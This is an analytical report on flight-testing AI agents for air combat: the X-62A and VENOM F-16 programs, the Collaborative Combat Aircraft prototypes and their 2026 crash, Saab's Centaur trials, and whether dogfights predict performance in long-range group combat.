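HAVE DREIDEL is the most relevant to safety. If its software supervised an AI agent instead of a human pilot, it went further than the 2024 Guardrails tests by Singletary and colleagues. DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026) suggests that the outside developer's agent was used to evaluate the safety limits, but Kohler and InternetUA list the agent and the limits separately, so they may never have flown together.

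### The planned radar

Both programs took place during the X-62A's Mission Systems Upgrade, which the Defense Department's Test Resource Management Center is funding. The upgrade will add more computing power, room for more sensors, modern data links and RTX's PhantomStrike, a compact, air-cooled radar that steers its beam electronically. Kohler told Air & Space Forces Magazine that he expected installation, ground tests and a few limited flights by the end of 2026, with more elaborate tests to resume in early 2027.

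A radar would make up for the infrared sensor's main weakness, because it measures range directly from the time an echo takes to return. But an enemy can detect and jam the radar's signal. With both sensors, an agent could combine the radar's range with the infrared pod's direction, and rely on the pod alone if jamming made the radar useless. It would also have to decide what to do when the two disagreed. Testers could then find out how the agent fights when some of its information is wrong, which no published test on the X-62A has shown.

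The new data links could also make it easier to test the X-62A with other aircraft. InternetUA reports that the school held a symposium in August to plan research flights for fiscal years 2027 and 2028. The organizers had hoped to identify three test scenarios but received more than 30 proposals. It is unclear whether any proposal involves jamming or an opponent that tries to break the agent's track.

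## Modified F-16s and Collaborative Combat Aircraft

The X-62A is only one aircraft, so DARPA and the Air Force have converted a group of ordinary F-16s that AI agents can fly with a pilot on board. The program is called VENOM (Viper Experimentation and Next-gen Operations Model), and an agent first controlled one of its jets in July 2026. The Air Force is also buying Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCAs), uncrewed jets that will fly alongside crewed fighters. It ordered the first two types into production in June 2026, before any VENOM jet had flown under AI control.

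### Why one jet was not enough

A single jet isn't enough to test teamwork between AI-flown aircraft. The others can be simulated, but then only one aircraft has real sensors, real delays and a real engine. Testing also stops whenever the jet is in the hangar for an upgrade.

The X-62A also differs from the fighters it stands in for. During the ACE flights, its simulation system may have corrected some differences between the simulator and the aircraft, but an ordinary F-16 has no such system. King reports in *Autonomous F-16 program advances with modifications, simulations* that Maj. Trent McMullen, who oversees part of the VENOM work, described the goal as testing autonomy on a fighter "with real mission systems and capabilities". HAVE HEAT has since given an X-62A agent data from one real sensor, but an F-16 from the fleet already has a radar and a full set of combat equipment.

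Several jets also collect data faster than one. Four jets flying 250 hours a year each would log 1,000 hours in a year, while the X-62A would need four years at that rate. If a particular kind of failure never occurred in those 1,000 hours, engineers could conclude with 95 percent confidence that it happens less than about once in 330 hours. A thousand hours is far too few to estimate a crash rate, but it would be enough for a useful estimate of hours per disengagement if engineers left the agent unchanged for long enough.

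### The VENOM kit

The first three F-16s arrived at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida in April 2024, according to Shephard Media's *USAF’s VENOM programme advances with modifications and autonomous testing*. The last F-16 landed there on April 1, 2025. Three others were then in a nearby hangar for modification, so the group has at least four jets. DARPA and the Air Force did not give the total when they announced the first AI-controlled flights.

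Contractors from the ACE program designed the VENOM Autonomy Kit, which connects an agent to the jet. The pilot flips a switch to give the agent control and flips it back to retake control. An F-16 pilot normally sets the thrust by hand, so engineers added an automatic throttle. Without it, an agent could steer the jet but not manage its speed, and managing speed often decides a turning fight.

James Valpiani, who ran the Test Pilot School during the 2023 dogfights and later moved to DARPA, said the team had automated the flight controls and sensors "without changing the jet's core software". If engineers had rewritten that software, they would have had to show again that the jet flew safely with a person at the controls. Leaving it alone also means that a pilot who flips the switch gets back a familiar F-16, and it should make the kit easier to install on more jets. DARPA describes the connection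 only as a "novel interface" with the flight controls and mission systems, so it is unclear where the agent's commands enter the system.

The kit's limits have to protect the pilot as well as the jet. McMullen told King that engineers would use an F-16 flight simulator to confirm that the agent can't exceed its envelope "regardless of the commands given to it". They also planned to examine how to handle aggressive maneuvers that a pilot's body can tolerate. Have Remy had shown that a maneuver can be safe for the airframe but still bad for the people inside.

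### From simulation to the first AI-controlled flights

VENOM's agents began fighting in simulation in 2024, first one against one and then two against two, both within and beyond visual range. McMullen said engineers could run a single scenario 1,000 times, study how the agent's decisions varied and recommend changes to its developers. A thousand runs are enough to estimate an agent's win rate fairly precisely. If it won 600, its true win rate in that scenario would probably be between 57 and 63 percent. But the estimate applies only to the simulator, and more runs don't narrow the gap between simulation and flight.

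In 2025 King reported that a fully modified jet might be ready to begin testing within 18 months of the first arrivals, or by about October 2025. Flights began in June 2026, about eight months later. The program may have slipped by less than that, because King may have meant the start of ground testing, and months of ground tests on the engines and other systems came before the first flight.

The June flights checked that the modified aircraft worked with a pilot flying. In July the team let an agent take control, according to the U.S. Air Force's *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests*. Tim Stevens, one of the test pilots, called getting into the air a "starting line". Neither the Air Force nor DARPA has reported which agent flew, what maneuvers it performed or how often a pilot took over. The flights showed that the equipment works on a standard F-16. X-62A flights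 had already shown that an agent can control a fighter.

VENOM changes who does the testing. Developmental testers, who check whether a system works as designed, share a base and an aircraft with operational testers, who ask whether it would be useful to a squadron. Lt. Col. Jeremy Castor, the program's operational test lead, told King that this lets them work together daily. An agent that meets all its technical requirements but flies in a way no wingman could follow should therefore draw criticism early.

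### Several aircraft beyond visual range

DARPA will use the VENOM jets in Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR), the successor to its ACE program. AIR's agents will fight beyond visual range and in groups, which the Air Force considers more likely in a future war than a gun duel between two jets.

Decisions are harder in team combat than in a one-on-one fight, where there is only one opponent to attack. With four aircraft on each side, a team can assign targets in 4⁴ = 256 ways at any moment, not counting choices about when to shoot. Training is also harder because, when a team wins, the algorithm has to determine which aircraft's choices helped. An aircraft that only drew an enemy's attention may have contributed more than the one that fired.

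Adding aircraft to a flight test also adds ways to collide. Testers have to watch the distance between every pair of aircraft, and two aircraft form one pair, four form six, and eight form 28. Long-range combat reduces some of this risk because opponents stay miles apart, and testers can assign them different altitudes without ruining the fight. Teammates may still fly fairly close together.

Missile combat also changes what the simulator must model accurately. In a dogfight, errors in drag or engine thrust can determine which aircraft gets to shoot. A missile fight depends heavily on when a radar detects the opponent, how jamming affects the radar, and whether a missile launched from a given distance would hit. Testers can measure an F-16's drag in ordinary flights, but they can't fire hundreds of missiles to check a model that predicts hits. One of DARPA's aims for AIR is to make models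 more predictive, and this may be the hardest part. An agent could win thousands of simulated fights because the simulator assumes its missile is better than it is, and real flights with simulated missiles would repeat the same assumption.

Valpiani acknowledged that "many hard questions remain" about how combat AI performs and how far people should trust it in the confusion of modern warfare. As of July, AIR had announced plans to fly several agents in live scenarios but had not announced any results from fights between groups of real aircraft.

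### The first two uncrewed jets

The Air Force began developing CCAs without waiting for AIR. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)* (2025) describes them as large jet-powered drones, directed by human pilots, that could fight other aircraft, attack ground targets, jam enemy electronics or gather intelligence. General Atomics builds the YFQ-42A and Anduril the YFQ-44A. The "Y" marks a prototype and does not appear in the names of production versions.

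Each aircraft has two layers of software. The aircraft's maker supplies the flight autonomy, which handles the basics of flying, including the autopilot. The mission autonomy turns a person's broad directions into maneuvers for the flight software to carry out. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* calls this second layer the "AI pilot". For the prototypes, the Air Force assigned mission autonomy to other companies, with Collins Aerospace's Sidekick software on the YFQ-42A and Shield AI's on the YFQ-44A, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Working with Collins, Shield AI to Build Autonomy Software*.

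The layers connect through a standard the government owns, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA). A reference architecture specifies how the parts of a system connect and what information they exchange. If every supplier follows A-GRA, the Air Force can replace one company's mission software with another's without redesigning the aircraft. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture* says the standard is meant to prevent "vendor lock", in which a customer can't leave a supplier because no other company's product fits.

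A common interface ensures that the software will connect to the aircraft, but the combination may still fly poorly. When Sun and Tan's F-16 agent flew a simulated F-22, its commands were always in the correct format, but it could win only when the controller had the right settings. Testers will therefore have to check each pairing of software and aircraft. Three suppliers and two aircraft make six pairings, and each major update creates new ones.

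| Date | CCA milestone |
|---|---|
| August 27, 2025 | YFQ-42A makes its first flight |
| February 2026 | Both types fly with mission autonomy, the YFQ-44A on February 24 |
| Early April 2026 | Operators, not test pilots, fly the YFQ-44A from Edwards |
| April 6, 2026 | A YFQ-42A crashes after takeoff |
| May 21, 2026 | General Atomics announces the YFQ-42A's return to flight |
| June 17, 2026 | The Air Force announces production contracts for both types |
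| July 2026 | YFQ-44A fires its first missile |
| November 2026 | YFQ-42A fires its first missile |

ASDNews' *Collaborative Combat Aircraft Takes to Air for Flight Testing* (2025) gives the first-flight date, and Aviation Week's *Collaborative Combat Aircraft Prototypes Progress On Autonomy Tests* (2026) reports the February flights. General Atomics told Air Force Times, in *US Air Force’s CCA program advances with auto-flying software integration*, that in one test with Sidekick a person on the ground sent commands to the YFQ-42A for more than four hours and the aircraft followed them accurately. This is good evidence that the software follows commands, but hardly any evidence of how it would perform in a fight. None of the CCA tests announced so far appears to have included a dogfight.

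### What came from ACE

DARPA and the Air Force started VENOM under ACE, and ACE's contractors built the kit. AIR's managers had worked on the earlier flights. Valpiani managed AIR until July 2026. His successor, Patrick Highland, led the nine-pilot trust experiment, and their deputy, Terry Wilson, managed the Air Force Research Laboratory program that shared the X-62A with ACE in December 2022.

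The CCAs are more loosely connected to ACE, mainly through Shield AI. The company bought Heron Systems, whose agent won the AlphaDogfight Trials, then flew its agents on the X-62A and now writes mission software for CCAs. Some of its engineers' experience very likely carried over, but no public account appears to trace any part of Falco, or of the agent that flew Secretary Kendall, to the YFQ-44A. ACE's agents also had a different job. They controlled the stick and throttle from moment to moment in a dogfight, whereas a CCA's mission software has to carry out a person's broader instructions.

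Collins has a weaker link to ACE. It supported the first phase of the program's research on pilots' trust, which involved measuring people rather than writing agents. Ryan Bunge, a Collins vice president, credited the Sidekick flight to "nearly a decade" of investment, so by the company's account the work began before ACE did.

Officials tend to describe these programs as one continuous effort. DARPA wrote in July that the capabilities developed under AIR would ultimately enable CCA and other programs. That may happen, but both CCA prototypes had flown with mission autonomy five months before an agent controlled a VENOM jet. VENOM's flights therefore can't have prepared the software for those tests, though they could still help with later versions. When the Air Force announced the production contracts, it credited "decades of responsible, semi-autonomous flight development" and did not mention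 ACE.

### The April crash

The CCA program's first serious accident occurred on April 6, 2026, when a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after taking off from an airport that General Atomics owns in the California desert. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the crash, which was unrelated to the AI pilot, to an autopilot miscalculation involving the aircraft's weight and center of gravity.

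Weight and center of gravity matter most at low speed. An aircraft's minimum flying speed rises with the square root of its weight, so an aircraft 10 percent heavier than the autopilot assumes needs about 5 percent more speed to stay in the air. If the center of gravity is farther back than the autopilot assumes, the same elevator movement raises the nose more, and the autopilot may overcorrect. General Atomics hasn't disclosed the direction or size of its error.

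ACE could not have exposed a fault like this, because pilots flew the X-62A's takeoffs and landings and the agents took over only at altitude. The YFQ-42A's flight software handles takeoff and landing at the push of a button. A pilot aboard the X-62A, ready to take the controls, might also have caught the mistake. An aircraft has little height to lose just after takeoff, so a remote operator would have had only a few seconds to notice the problem and respond over a radio link.

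Flight testing of the YFQ-42A stopped for about six weeks while the company and the Air Force reviewed the accident and updated the software, but ground testing continued. Col. Timothy Helfrich, who manages the Air Force's fighter programs, responded to concerns about the crash by saying that the program "was and is set up to learn". The Air Force argued that it is better to accept risk in development than in operations. This is a fair defense of losing an uncrewed prototype over a desert, which is much less serious than losing a crewed aircraft, but it does less to explain why ground tests and simulations missed an error in something as basic as the aircraft's weight.

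### Replacing the safety pilot

On the X-62A, the safety pilot was the last protection when an agent, an automatic limit or a sensor failed. Without a pilot on board, other people or systems have to do each part of that job.

The flight software is the obvious place to enforce limits on speed, load and altitude. It sits between the mission software and the control surfaces, so it can block a dangerous command, and it stays the same when the Air Force changes mission software suppliers. That would give it a role similar to the X-62A's safety trips. But a trip on the X-62A hands the jet to a person, while a CCA's flight software has to keep flying the aircraft after it blocks a command, and the April failure was in the flight software. The Air Force hasn't published the limits it uses or how it tests them.

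A remote operator can replace some of the pilot's judgment but cannot respond as quickly. Suppose the signal's round trip takes one second and the operator needs another second to react. An aircraft flying at 500 knots covers about 1,700 feet in those two seconds. Two jets on a collision course in one of ACE's head-on passes could have met in about half that time. An operator on the ground could tell a CCA to leave a fight, but could not step in at the last moment as a safety pilot might.

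Flight termination protects people on the ground by deliberately ending the flight of an aircraft that is out of control. An unnecessary safety trip during ACE meant losing one test point, but an unnecessary termination destroys the aircraft. If 150 CCAs each flew 200 hours a year and their termination systems fired wrongly once every 1,000 hours, the Air Force would lose 30 aircraft annually. The termination system must therefore have a much higher threshold than a safety trip, so other software has to handle most problems.

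Lost links are the most difficult case, because an enemy can cause them on purpose. A drone that loses contact during a peacetime test can fly to a preset point, wait and then land. If drones always did this in a war, an opponent with a good jammer could send the whole fleet home. A drone that continued its mission would be useful for longer, but nobody could call it back. The rule that suits testing may therefore be wrong for combat, and a good safety record under the testing rule would be little evidence of safety under a combat rule.

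In their announcements about the CCA flights, the Air Force and the manufacturers do not explain what the aircraft do when they lose contact or whether they carry termination systems. Some secrecy is reasonable, since an enemy who knew how the aircraft respond to a lost link could exploit it. But the Air Force could still say whether it has tested a lost link in flight and whether the aircraft responded as intended.

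### The missile shots

The same problem affects weapons. In July 2026, the YFQ-44A became the first CCA to fire a missile, a radar-guided air-to-air AIM-120, over the Mojave Desert (D'Urso, 2026, *YFQ-44A CCA Fires AIM-120 AMRAAM for the First Time*). The YFQ-42A fired one from its internal weapons bay in November. Both aircraft aimed at digital targets (DefenseScoop, 2026, *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics*), so the shots tested whether an aircraft could release a missile safely and pass it the right data, but not whether it could find and destroy a real opponent.

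Testers approached the shots in steps, much as they had on the X-62A. *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* (Rogoway, 2026) reports that the YFQ-42A first carried inert missiles, and that the Air Force used those flights to check the aircraft's handling, its data link with the weapon and whether it carried out operators' commands precisely.

The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* emphasized "the retention of human oversight for weapon release" in its summary of the July test. If that means a person has to approve each shot, a CCA can't fire when jamming cuts its link, and commanders would be under pressure to authorize shots in advance. If it means only that a person can call off an attack, a CCA that loses its link could still fire, and no one could stop it. The Air Force hasn't said which it means, and the two policies differ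 most when links are jammed, as they are likely to be in a war.

### Buying the aircraft before choosing the software

The Air Force signed its production contracts about a year before it expects to choose a main supplier of mission software. The contracts cover the first three batches of aircraft, and Secretary Troy Meink wants more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*, Helfrich said the price is classified but meets the goal of about a third of the cost of an F-35, or less than roughly $30 million each. He also said the April crash played no part in the decision. Ryan (2026) reported in *Air Force CCA Aircraft Move Into Early Production* that Anduril's Ohio factory had finished its first aircraft by the end of July. Rogoway now says the plan is for 500 or more of these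 first two types by 2032.

Six companies can compete to supply the software over the next six years. The Air Force is paying three of them, Anduril, Collins and Shield AI, for a first six-month phase that ends around mid-December 2026. It will then keep one or two for another six months and choose a main supplier by summer 2027. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*, the service will pay the full license fee only if the software meets operators' needs, judged by their feedback and by its performance in combat. Until there is a war, the Air Force will have to judge the software mostly by feedback and exercises. Operators' opinions are valuable, but tying payment partly to them gives suppliers a reason to make their software seem dependable as well as to make it dependable.

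The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, has criticized this kind of haste in general. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that 18 of 40 programs on the Pentagon's fast-track path between 2018 and 2025 had started with immature technologies. It recommended that such programs begin with mature technology or develop the immature parts separately, and the Pentagon agreed. The report did not assess CCAs individually, so the criticism isn't aimed at them. Buying the software separately resembles what GAO recommended, because a late AI pilot need not delay the airframe. But the Air Force may end up with finished aircraft that can't yet do their job because the software isn't ready.

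The Air Force has also been vague about initial operational test and evaluation, the independent testing that normally comes before a new aircraft enters service. Testers use it to find out whether ordinary crews can operate a system effectively in realistic conditions. Officials left this stage out when they described their plans for the CCAs' Experimental Operations Unit. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Coming Soon* reports that Dale White, a senior acquisition official, said the omission was deliberate. He didn't want to call the unit's work flight testing and preferred "operator orientation".

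A good reason to give operators the aircraft early is that they can discover problems engineers wouldn't think of. The unit flew the YFQ-44A from Edwards in April. The service has also held a multi-day exercise at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, which MeriTalk's *Air Force Tests Collaborative Combat Aircraft in Operational Exercise* describes as going beyond a traditional flight-test environment. But people developing an aircraft's tactics have a stake in its success, and orientation has no pass-or-fail standard, whereas independent testers can conclude that a system isn't ready.

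Both types are due to take part in another exercise, Emerald Flag, in December 2026. An Air Force spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the service would release "limited details" afterward and would not discuss its test plans or desired outcomes beforehand. Outsiders will therefore find it hard to judge whether the aircraft met the service's goals.

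## Whether close-range dogfighting is a valid test of air combat AI

The Air Force expects its uncrewed jets to fight mostly at long range and in groups, but ACE tested its agents in dogfights between two aircraft. Those dogfights are good evidence that an agent can control a fighter and fairly good evidence that people can test it safely near another aircraft, but they are weak evidence that the agent would win in a war.

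### Control and safe testing

DARPA treated dogfights as a qualifying test, partly because student pilots learn them early. It never claimed that they would be common. Dan Javorsek, ACE's first manager, said in DARPA's 2019 announcement that the fights would get harder and more realistic only once pilots were confident that the agents could handle "bounded, transparent and predictable behaviors".

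A gun fight is a demanding test of control because small errors have large effects. In the AlphaDogfight Trials, an agent had to keep its opponent within 1 degree of its nose. At 3,000 feet, a shot aimed 3 degrees off misses by about 157 feet, while a guided missile can correct an error of that size in flight. The opponent also keeps reacting, so an agent can't succeed by repeating a memorized sequence. Bad flying shows up quickly. At the first AlphaDogfight trial, for example, the agents had trouble just flying the aircraft.

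A dogfight is also better than a long-range fight for finding out whether people can test an agent near another aircraft, because long-range opponents may never come within miles of each other. James Valpiani, who ran the Test Pilot School during the 2023 dogfights, told Defense One that the agents had shown "some behaviors that are different than what we expect to see". It is much better to discover such behavior with a safety pilot on board than in an uncrewed jet flying beside a crewed one. But ACE's agents had only one other aircraft to avoid, and it transmitted its position to them. An agent that must avoid several aircraft, using sensors that sometimes lose track of them, could fail in ways that ACE's tests could not reveal.

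Dogfights also have a clear outcome, which makes it easy to train and compare agents, although the outcome depends on the scoring rules. Pilots respect the test, and they can judge an agent's turns because they have flown the same ones. That makes dogfights useful for studying trust, but pilots' respect for the test doesn't mean it predicts much.

Dogfighting may be a good early test for people but a poor one for software, because it doesn't check for abilities that nearly everyone has. A student pilot who has learned to dogfight can already understand an order, recognize an aircraft and notice that something looks odd. An agent that passes the same test may have only the abilities it needed to pass. Falco, the AlphaDogfight winner, could outshoot an expert pilot but couldn't accept instructions.

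### Kills by gun and missile since 1965

The main objection to using dogfights as a test is that fighters now rarely shoot each other down that way. The best-known figures come from *Trends in Air-to-Air Combat* (Stillion, 2015), a study for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a US research institute. Stillion and his colleagues compiled a database of 1,467 victories over fixed-wing combat aircraft between 1965 and 2013, recording the weapon used in each.

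| Victories claimed | Total | With guns | Share with guns |
|---|---|---|---|
| By Israel in the Six-Day War, 1967 | 66 | 62 | 94% |
| By Israel in the Yom Kippur War, 1973 | 164 | 83 | 51% |
| By all countries after the Yom Kippur War, through 2013 | 498 | 30 | 6% |
| By all countries since about 1990 | 59 | 2 | 3% |

Missiles accounted for 440 of the 498 victories after the Yom Kippur War. A combat jet last shot down another with a gun in May 1988, when an Iranian F-4E hit an Iraqi Su-22M.

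Pilots often claim more victories than they achieve. Between December 1950 and July 1951, during the Korean War, American F-86 pilots claimed 45 Soviet MiGs but shot down 19, while the Soviet pilots claimed 37 F-86s but shot down 14. Stillion thinks fewer than half of the victories in his database may be real. But overclaiming would change the comparison between guns and missiles only if pilots did it much more with one weapon than with the other. Even if all 30 gun kills after 1973 were real and only a third of the missile kills were, guns would account for just 17 percent of the real gun and missile kills.

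The decline of the gun doesn't by itself prove that close combat declined, because pilots also fire missiles at short range. US crews in Vietnam scored most of their victories with missiles, but only two confirmed kills came from beyond visual range. The change in range came later. Stillion found that most victories since about 1990 began beyond visual range. In the 1991 Gulf War, 16 of 33 engagements between fixed-wing aircraft took place there, and only four or five of the 33 involved hard maneuvering. (He gives the number as four, but his percentages fit five.)

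Dogfights with a neutral start may not have been typical even when guns were the main weapon. Stillion writes that many of the great aces of the Second World War avoided turning fights as risky and unrewarding, and preferred to surprise an opponent, shoot and get away. In ACE's neutral starts, both sides knew about each other from the beginning, so an agent could not ambush its opponent and did not need to detect an ambush.

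These figures may not hold in future wars. Since 1990, the winning side has almost always had better sensors and longer-range weapons, and usually help from radar aircraft or ground controllers, so the data show how a stronger air force beats a weaker one. Two equal air forces, each jamming the other's radar, might end up at close range more often.

Weapons designers have been too optimistic about long-range combat before. In the late 1950s, American designers expected fighters to fire radar-guided missiles at bombers 10 or more nautical miles away. Over Vietnam, the targets were agile fighters mixed in with American aircraft, and crews usually had to get close enough to see their targets before firing. Only 8 percent of the AIM-7 radar-guided missiles they fired between 1965 and 1968 were successful.

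Stillion nevertheless expects capable air forces to avoid close combat. Pilots can now aim short-range missiles with a helmet sight, even at an opponent behind them. If both sides fire before either is hit, both will probably die, so neither gains much by being the better dogfighter. If Stillion is right, a gun fight is a poor model even of modern close combat, because getting behind the opponent no longer makes a pilot safe.

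Later wars support the trend, but the evidence is limited. Stillion's database runs through 2013, but its last victories date from September 2001. TWZ's *Saab’s Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025) says that the air war in Ukraine has also shown the importance of combat beyond visual range. The article gives no count of kills by weapon or distance, so it can't show how much the pattern has changed since 2001.

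### The part of the fight before the merge

A dogfight test leaves out much of what happened in the 1991 engagements. On average, crews of E-3 radar aircraft detected and identified Iraqi aircraft when they were more than 70 nautical miles from the American fighters. In the long-range engagements, the fighter pilots picked up their targets on their own radar at 42 miles and fired at 10. If the two sides were closing at 1,000 knots, more than three and a half minutes passed between the E-3's detection and the missile launch, all of it before the stage at which an ACE dogfight began.

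Much of that time goes into working out who is who. Military aircraft carry equipment that answers a coded radio query and so identifies them as friendly. An enemy doesn't give the right answer, but neither does a friendly aircraft whose equipment has failed. If there are F friendly and E enemy aircraft in the area, and a fraction f of the friendly sets have failed, the chance that a silent aircraft is friendly is

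P(friendly | no answer) = fF/(fF + E).

On the first day of the 1991 war, the coalition flew about 1,300 combat missions over Iraq, and the Iraqi Air Force flew just over 100 fighter sorties. Stillion assumes that 5 percent of the coalition's identification sets failed, which would leave about 65 friendly aircraft silent and give any silent aircraft about a 39 percent chance of being friendly. Four days later, with almost 800 coalition sorties and 25 Iraqi ones, the chance would be about 62 percent. An agent that treated every silent aircraft as hostile would have been wrong more often than right that day, however well it flew.

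This is why the coalition restricted when pilots could fire. They could attack any aircraft that an E-3 crew had declared hostile. Otherwise they needed two independent identifications, which only the F-15C could obtain without outside help. ACE's agents never had to decide whether the other aircraft was an enemy.

Shared information can matter as much as flying skill. Stillion cites a 2005 RAND study in which pilots in simulated combat more than doubled their kill ratio when they had a data link as well as voice radio. An agent fighting alone has no teammates to share information with, and it can't be deceived about an opponent's position if the opponent transmits it accurately.

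A simple calculation shows why a large improvement in dogfighting may do little for an air force. Suppose the chance of a kill is

P = p_detect × p_identify × p_position × p_hit,

where the factors are the chances of detecting the enemy in time, identifying it correctly, getting into a firing position and hitting it, each given success at the steps before. With values of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.5, P is about 17 percent. An agent that always reached a firing position would raise this to 21 percent. One that was no better at positioning but raised both detection and identification to 0.9 would reach 32 percent. A dogfight in which the agent already has its opponent's position measures mainly p_position and, with a gun, p_hit.

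The real values are unknown, and they depend on each other. For example, a pilot with more time to identify a target may get closer and become easier to shoot down. But an agent could win every dogfight and still be a poor fighter if it were bad at any of the other steps.

### Centaur on the Gripen E

The Swedish aircraft maker Saab and the German defense company Helsing started with long-range combat instead. In 2025 they let Centaur, an agent Helsing had trained with reinforcement learning, fly a Gripen E fighter over the Baltic Sea. According to TWZ, Saab says it could extend Centaur to close combat later. An agent can therefore fly long-range engagements in a real jet without first mastering dogfighting, though doing so might have made Centaur a better agent.

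Saab (2025) lists three flights, the first on May 28. The third, on June 3, was flown against a Gripen D with a human pilot. Shephard's *Saab and Helsing hail world-first as Gripen E aircraft flies with ‘Centaur’* reports that the first two were "conducted via a simulator", which contradicts Saab's announcement. Shephard may have confused a simulated opponent with a simulated flight.

Centaur had to maneuver against the other Gripen and cue the pilot to fire a simulated missile. The Gripen E tracked its opponent with its own sensors, and both sides had support from an airborne radar aircraft. Saab varied the starting distance and speed, and in some scenarios it switched off the data from the command system to test whether Centaur could work without it. In this respect the test was more realistic than ACE's dogfights.

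The safety arrangement was simpler than on the X-62A. Helsing (2025) says that a safety pilot could take back control at any time, and ZME Science reports that the pilot didn't need to. *Saab achieves a first, flying a Gripen E with Helsing's Centaur AI* (Felstead, 2025) explains that the Gripen E keeps software such as Centaur completely separate from its flight control system, so Saab could fly the agent outside military test ranges. Johan Segertoft, the head of Saab's Gripen business, told reporters that the jet was "not a test aircraft". But AIN's *Sweden's Saab Lifts Lid on AI Fighter Agent Development* (2026) calls it a trials aircraft, so he probably meant that it had the standard design and software.

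Distance also made the pilot's job easier. Two jets that start 20 nautical miles apart and close at 1,000 knots have 72 seconds before they meet, while the jets in ACE's nose-to-nose passes came within about a second of each other. The Centaur flights therefore provide much weaker evidence than the ACE flights about whether an agent is safe near another aircraft.

Outsiders also know little about how well Centaur fought, because neither company's announcement gives the number of engagements or their results. Helsing claims "human-level capabilities to control aircraft", which doesn't establish that Centaur can win a dogfight. Marcus Wandt, the Saab test pilot who flew with Centaur, went further and said it was "not a given" that a pilot would beat an AI-supported opponent. His opinion is informed, but he is also Saab's chief innovation officer. ACE withheld its win rates too, so outsiders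 can't compare the two programs' agents.

Several of the hardest parts of long-range combat were also missing. Felstead lists rules of engagement among Centaur's inputs, but the announcements mention no friendly or neutral aircraft that it could have mistaken for its opponent. They also don't mention jamming or decoys. The pilot made the final decision to fire. Felstead reported that later flights might involve two-against-one or two-against-two combat. TWZ quoted a more cautious plan, in which two AI-flown Gripens would fight two crewed aircraft in simulation.

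Saab has since made stronger claims about its own agents. In late October 2026 Peter Nilsson, its head of advanced programs, said they were ready for operational use after about two years of flights on the Gripen E, according to AIN. Their tasks included assessing an area, denying it to an enemy and judging bomb damage. Singsit (2026), in *Saab tests in-house AI agent in Gripen E beyond-visual-range trials*, reports that one also controlled the jet in long-range combat scenarios. Nilsson said the remaining obstacle was the customer's ability to absorb the agents, and that doing so could take "months, or single digits of years". Two years of flying supports such a claim better than three flights, but buyers would need to see how often the agents failed, and at which tasks.

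### What DARPA's managers said in 2026

DARPA's own managers don't treat the dogfights as settling how AI will perform at long range. Valpiani had overseen the 2023 dogfights and was running AIR, ACE's successor, by July 2026, when he acknowledged in a DARPA announcement that hard questions remained.

Valpiani told Aerospace America that the agents would now fly under "exactly the same conditions" as human pilots in training, and that the goal was combat between groups of aircraft "in realistic operational conditions". Training with real radars and several aircraft would go well beyond ACE. It would still differ from war, because pilots in training follow safety rules and simulate their missile shots.

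His successor, Patrick Highland, called the July flights of the modified F-16s only an "early glimpse" of what agents might do. He told Shephard in *AI-controlled F-16s advance towards autonomous multi-aircraft operations in US* that the "planned evolution" was to go from one aircraft to several. According to DARPA's *AIR*, the program will later transfer the software from crewed F-16s to an uncrewed combat aircraft.

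AIR's priorities closely match the critics' list of what a dogfight leaves out, which suggests that the earlier program's agents had not mastered those things. Inside Defense reported that DARPA, when looking for participants, wanted integrated sensors, methods that scale to larger fights, deceptive effects and the ability to adapt to "open-world problems", or situations nobody specified in advance. HSToday lists one of the program's two technical areas as fast, accurate models that "capture uncertainty".

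### A test plan for extending a dogfight result

Suppose an agent has won 70 percent of its dogfights against experienced pilots, and the Air Force wants to know how it would do in a four-against-four fight using its own imperfect sensors. Testers could start from the dogfight and change one condition at a time, returning to the original conditions after each test. If they changed three conditions at once and the win rate fell to 40 percent, they wouldn't know which change caused the drop. They would also have to keep the agent's software fixed throughout, which ACE didn't do.

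| Condition | In the dogfight | Change to test | What to record besides wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent's position | The opponent transmits it | Add errors, delays and gaps, then use only the agent's own sensors | How often the agent loses track, and for how long |
| Weapon | Gun | Simulated missiles with high and low hit rates | Missiles wasted |
| Starting distance | Within sight | 20, 40 and 70 nautical miles | When the agent fires and when it turns away |
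| Identification | The only other aircraft is an enemy | Add friendly and neutral aircraft, some of them silent, and rules on when to fire | Shots at the wrong aircraft or without permission |
| Deception | None | Jamming and decoys | Time spent on false targets |
| Number of aircraft | One against one | Two against one, then two against two and four against four | Near-collisions, and missiles that two teammates fire at the same target |
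| Opponent's tactics | Ordinary maneuvers | Pilots who have studied the agent and try to exploit it | Mistakes that pilots can provoke repeatedly |

Some changes depend on others. A fight that starts at 40 miles makes no sense with a gun, so testers have to use missiles and compare the result with a close-range missile fight. They should also vary the missile's hit rate widely, because real hit rates have. The Air Force's success rate with the AIM-7 rose from 8 percent in the early Vietnam War to 51 percent in the Gulf War. An agent trained to expect one of these rates might fire far too early or too late with the other.

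Testers have tried some of these changes separately. Saab varied the starting distance and cut off command data. *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the X-62A's agent used an infrared sensor to intercept a T-38. But these tests used different agents and aircraft, so the results don't show how much any one change would have hurt an ACE agent's performance.

Testers would need about 93 fights under each set of conditions to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the win rate from 70 to 50 percent. Testing the original dogfight and one version of each of the seven changes would take about 744 fights, or 75 flights at ten fights per flight. That is a lot for one aircraft, given that ACE made 21 flights in its first ten months, but it is feasible for a group of modified F-16s. Long-range fights take longer, so testers would actually need more flights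 than this.

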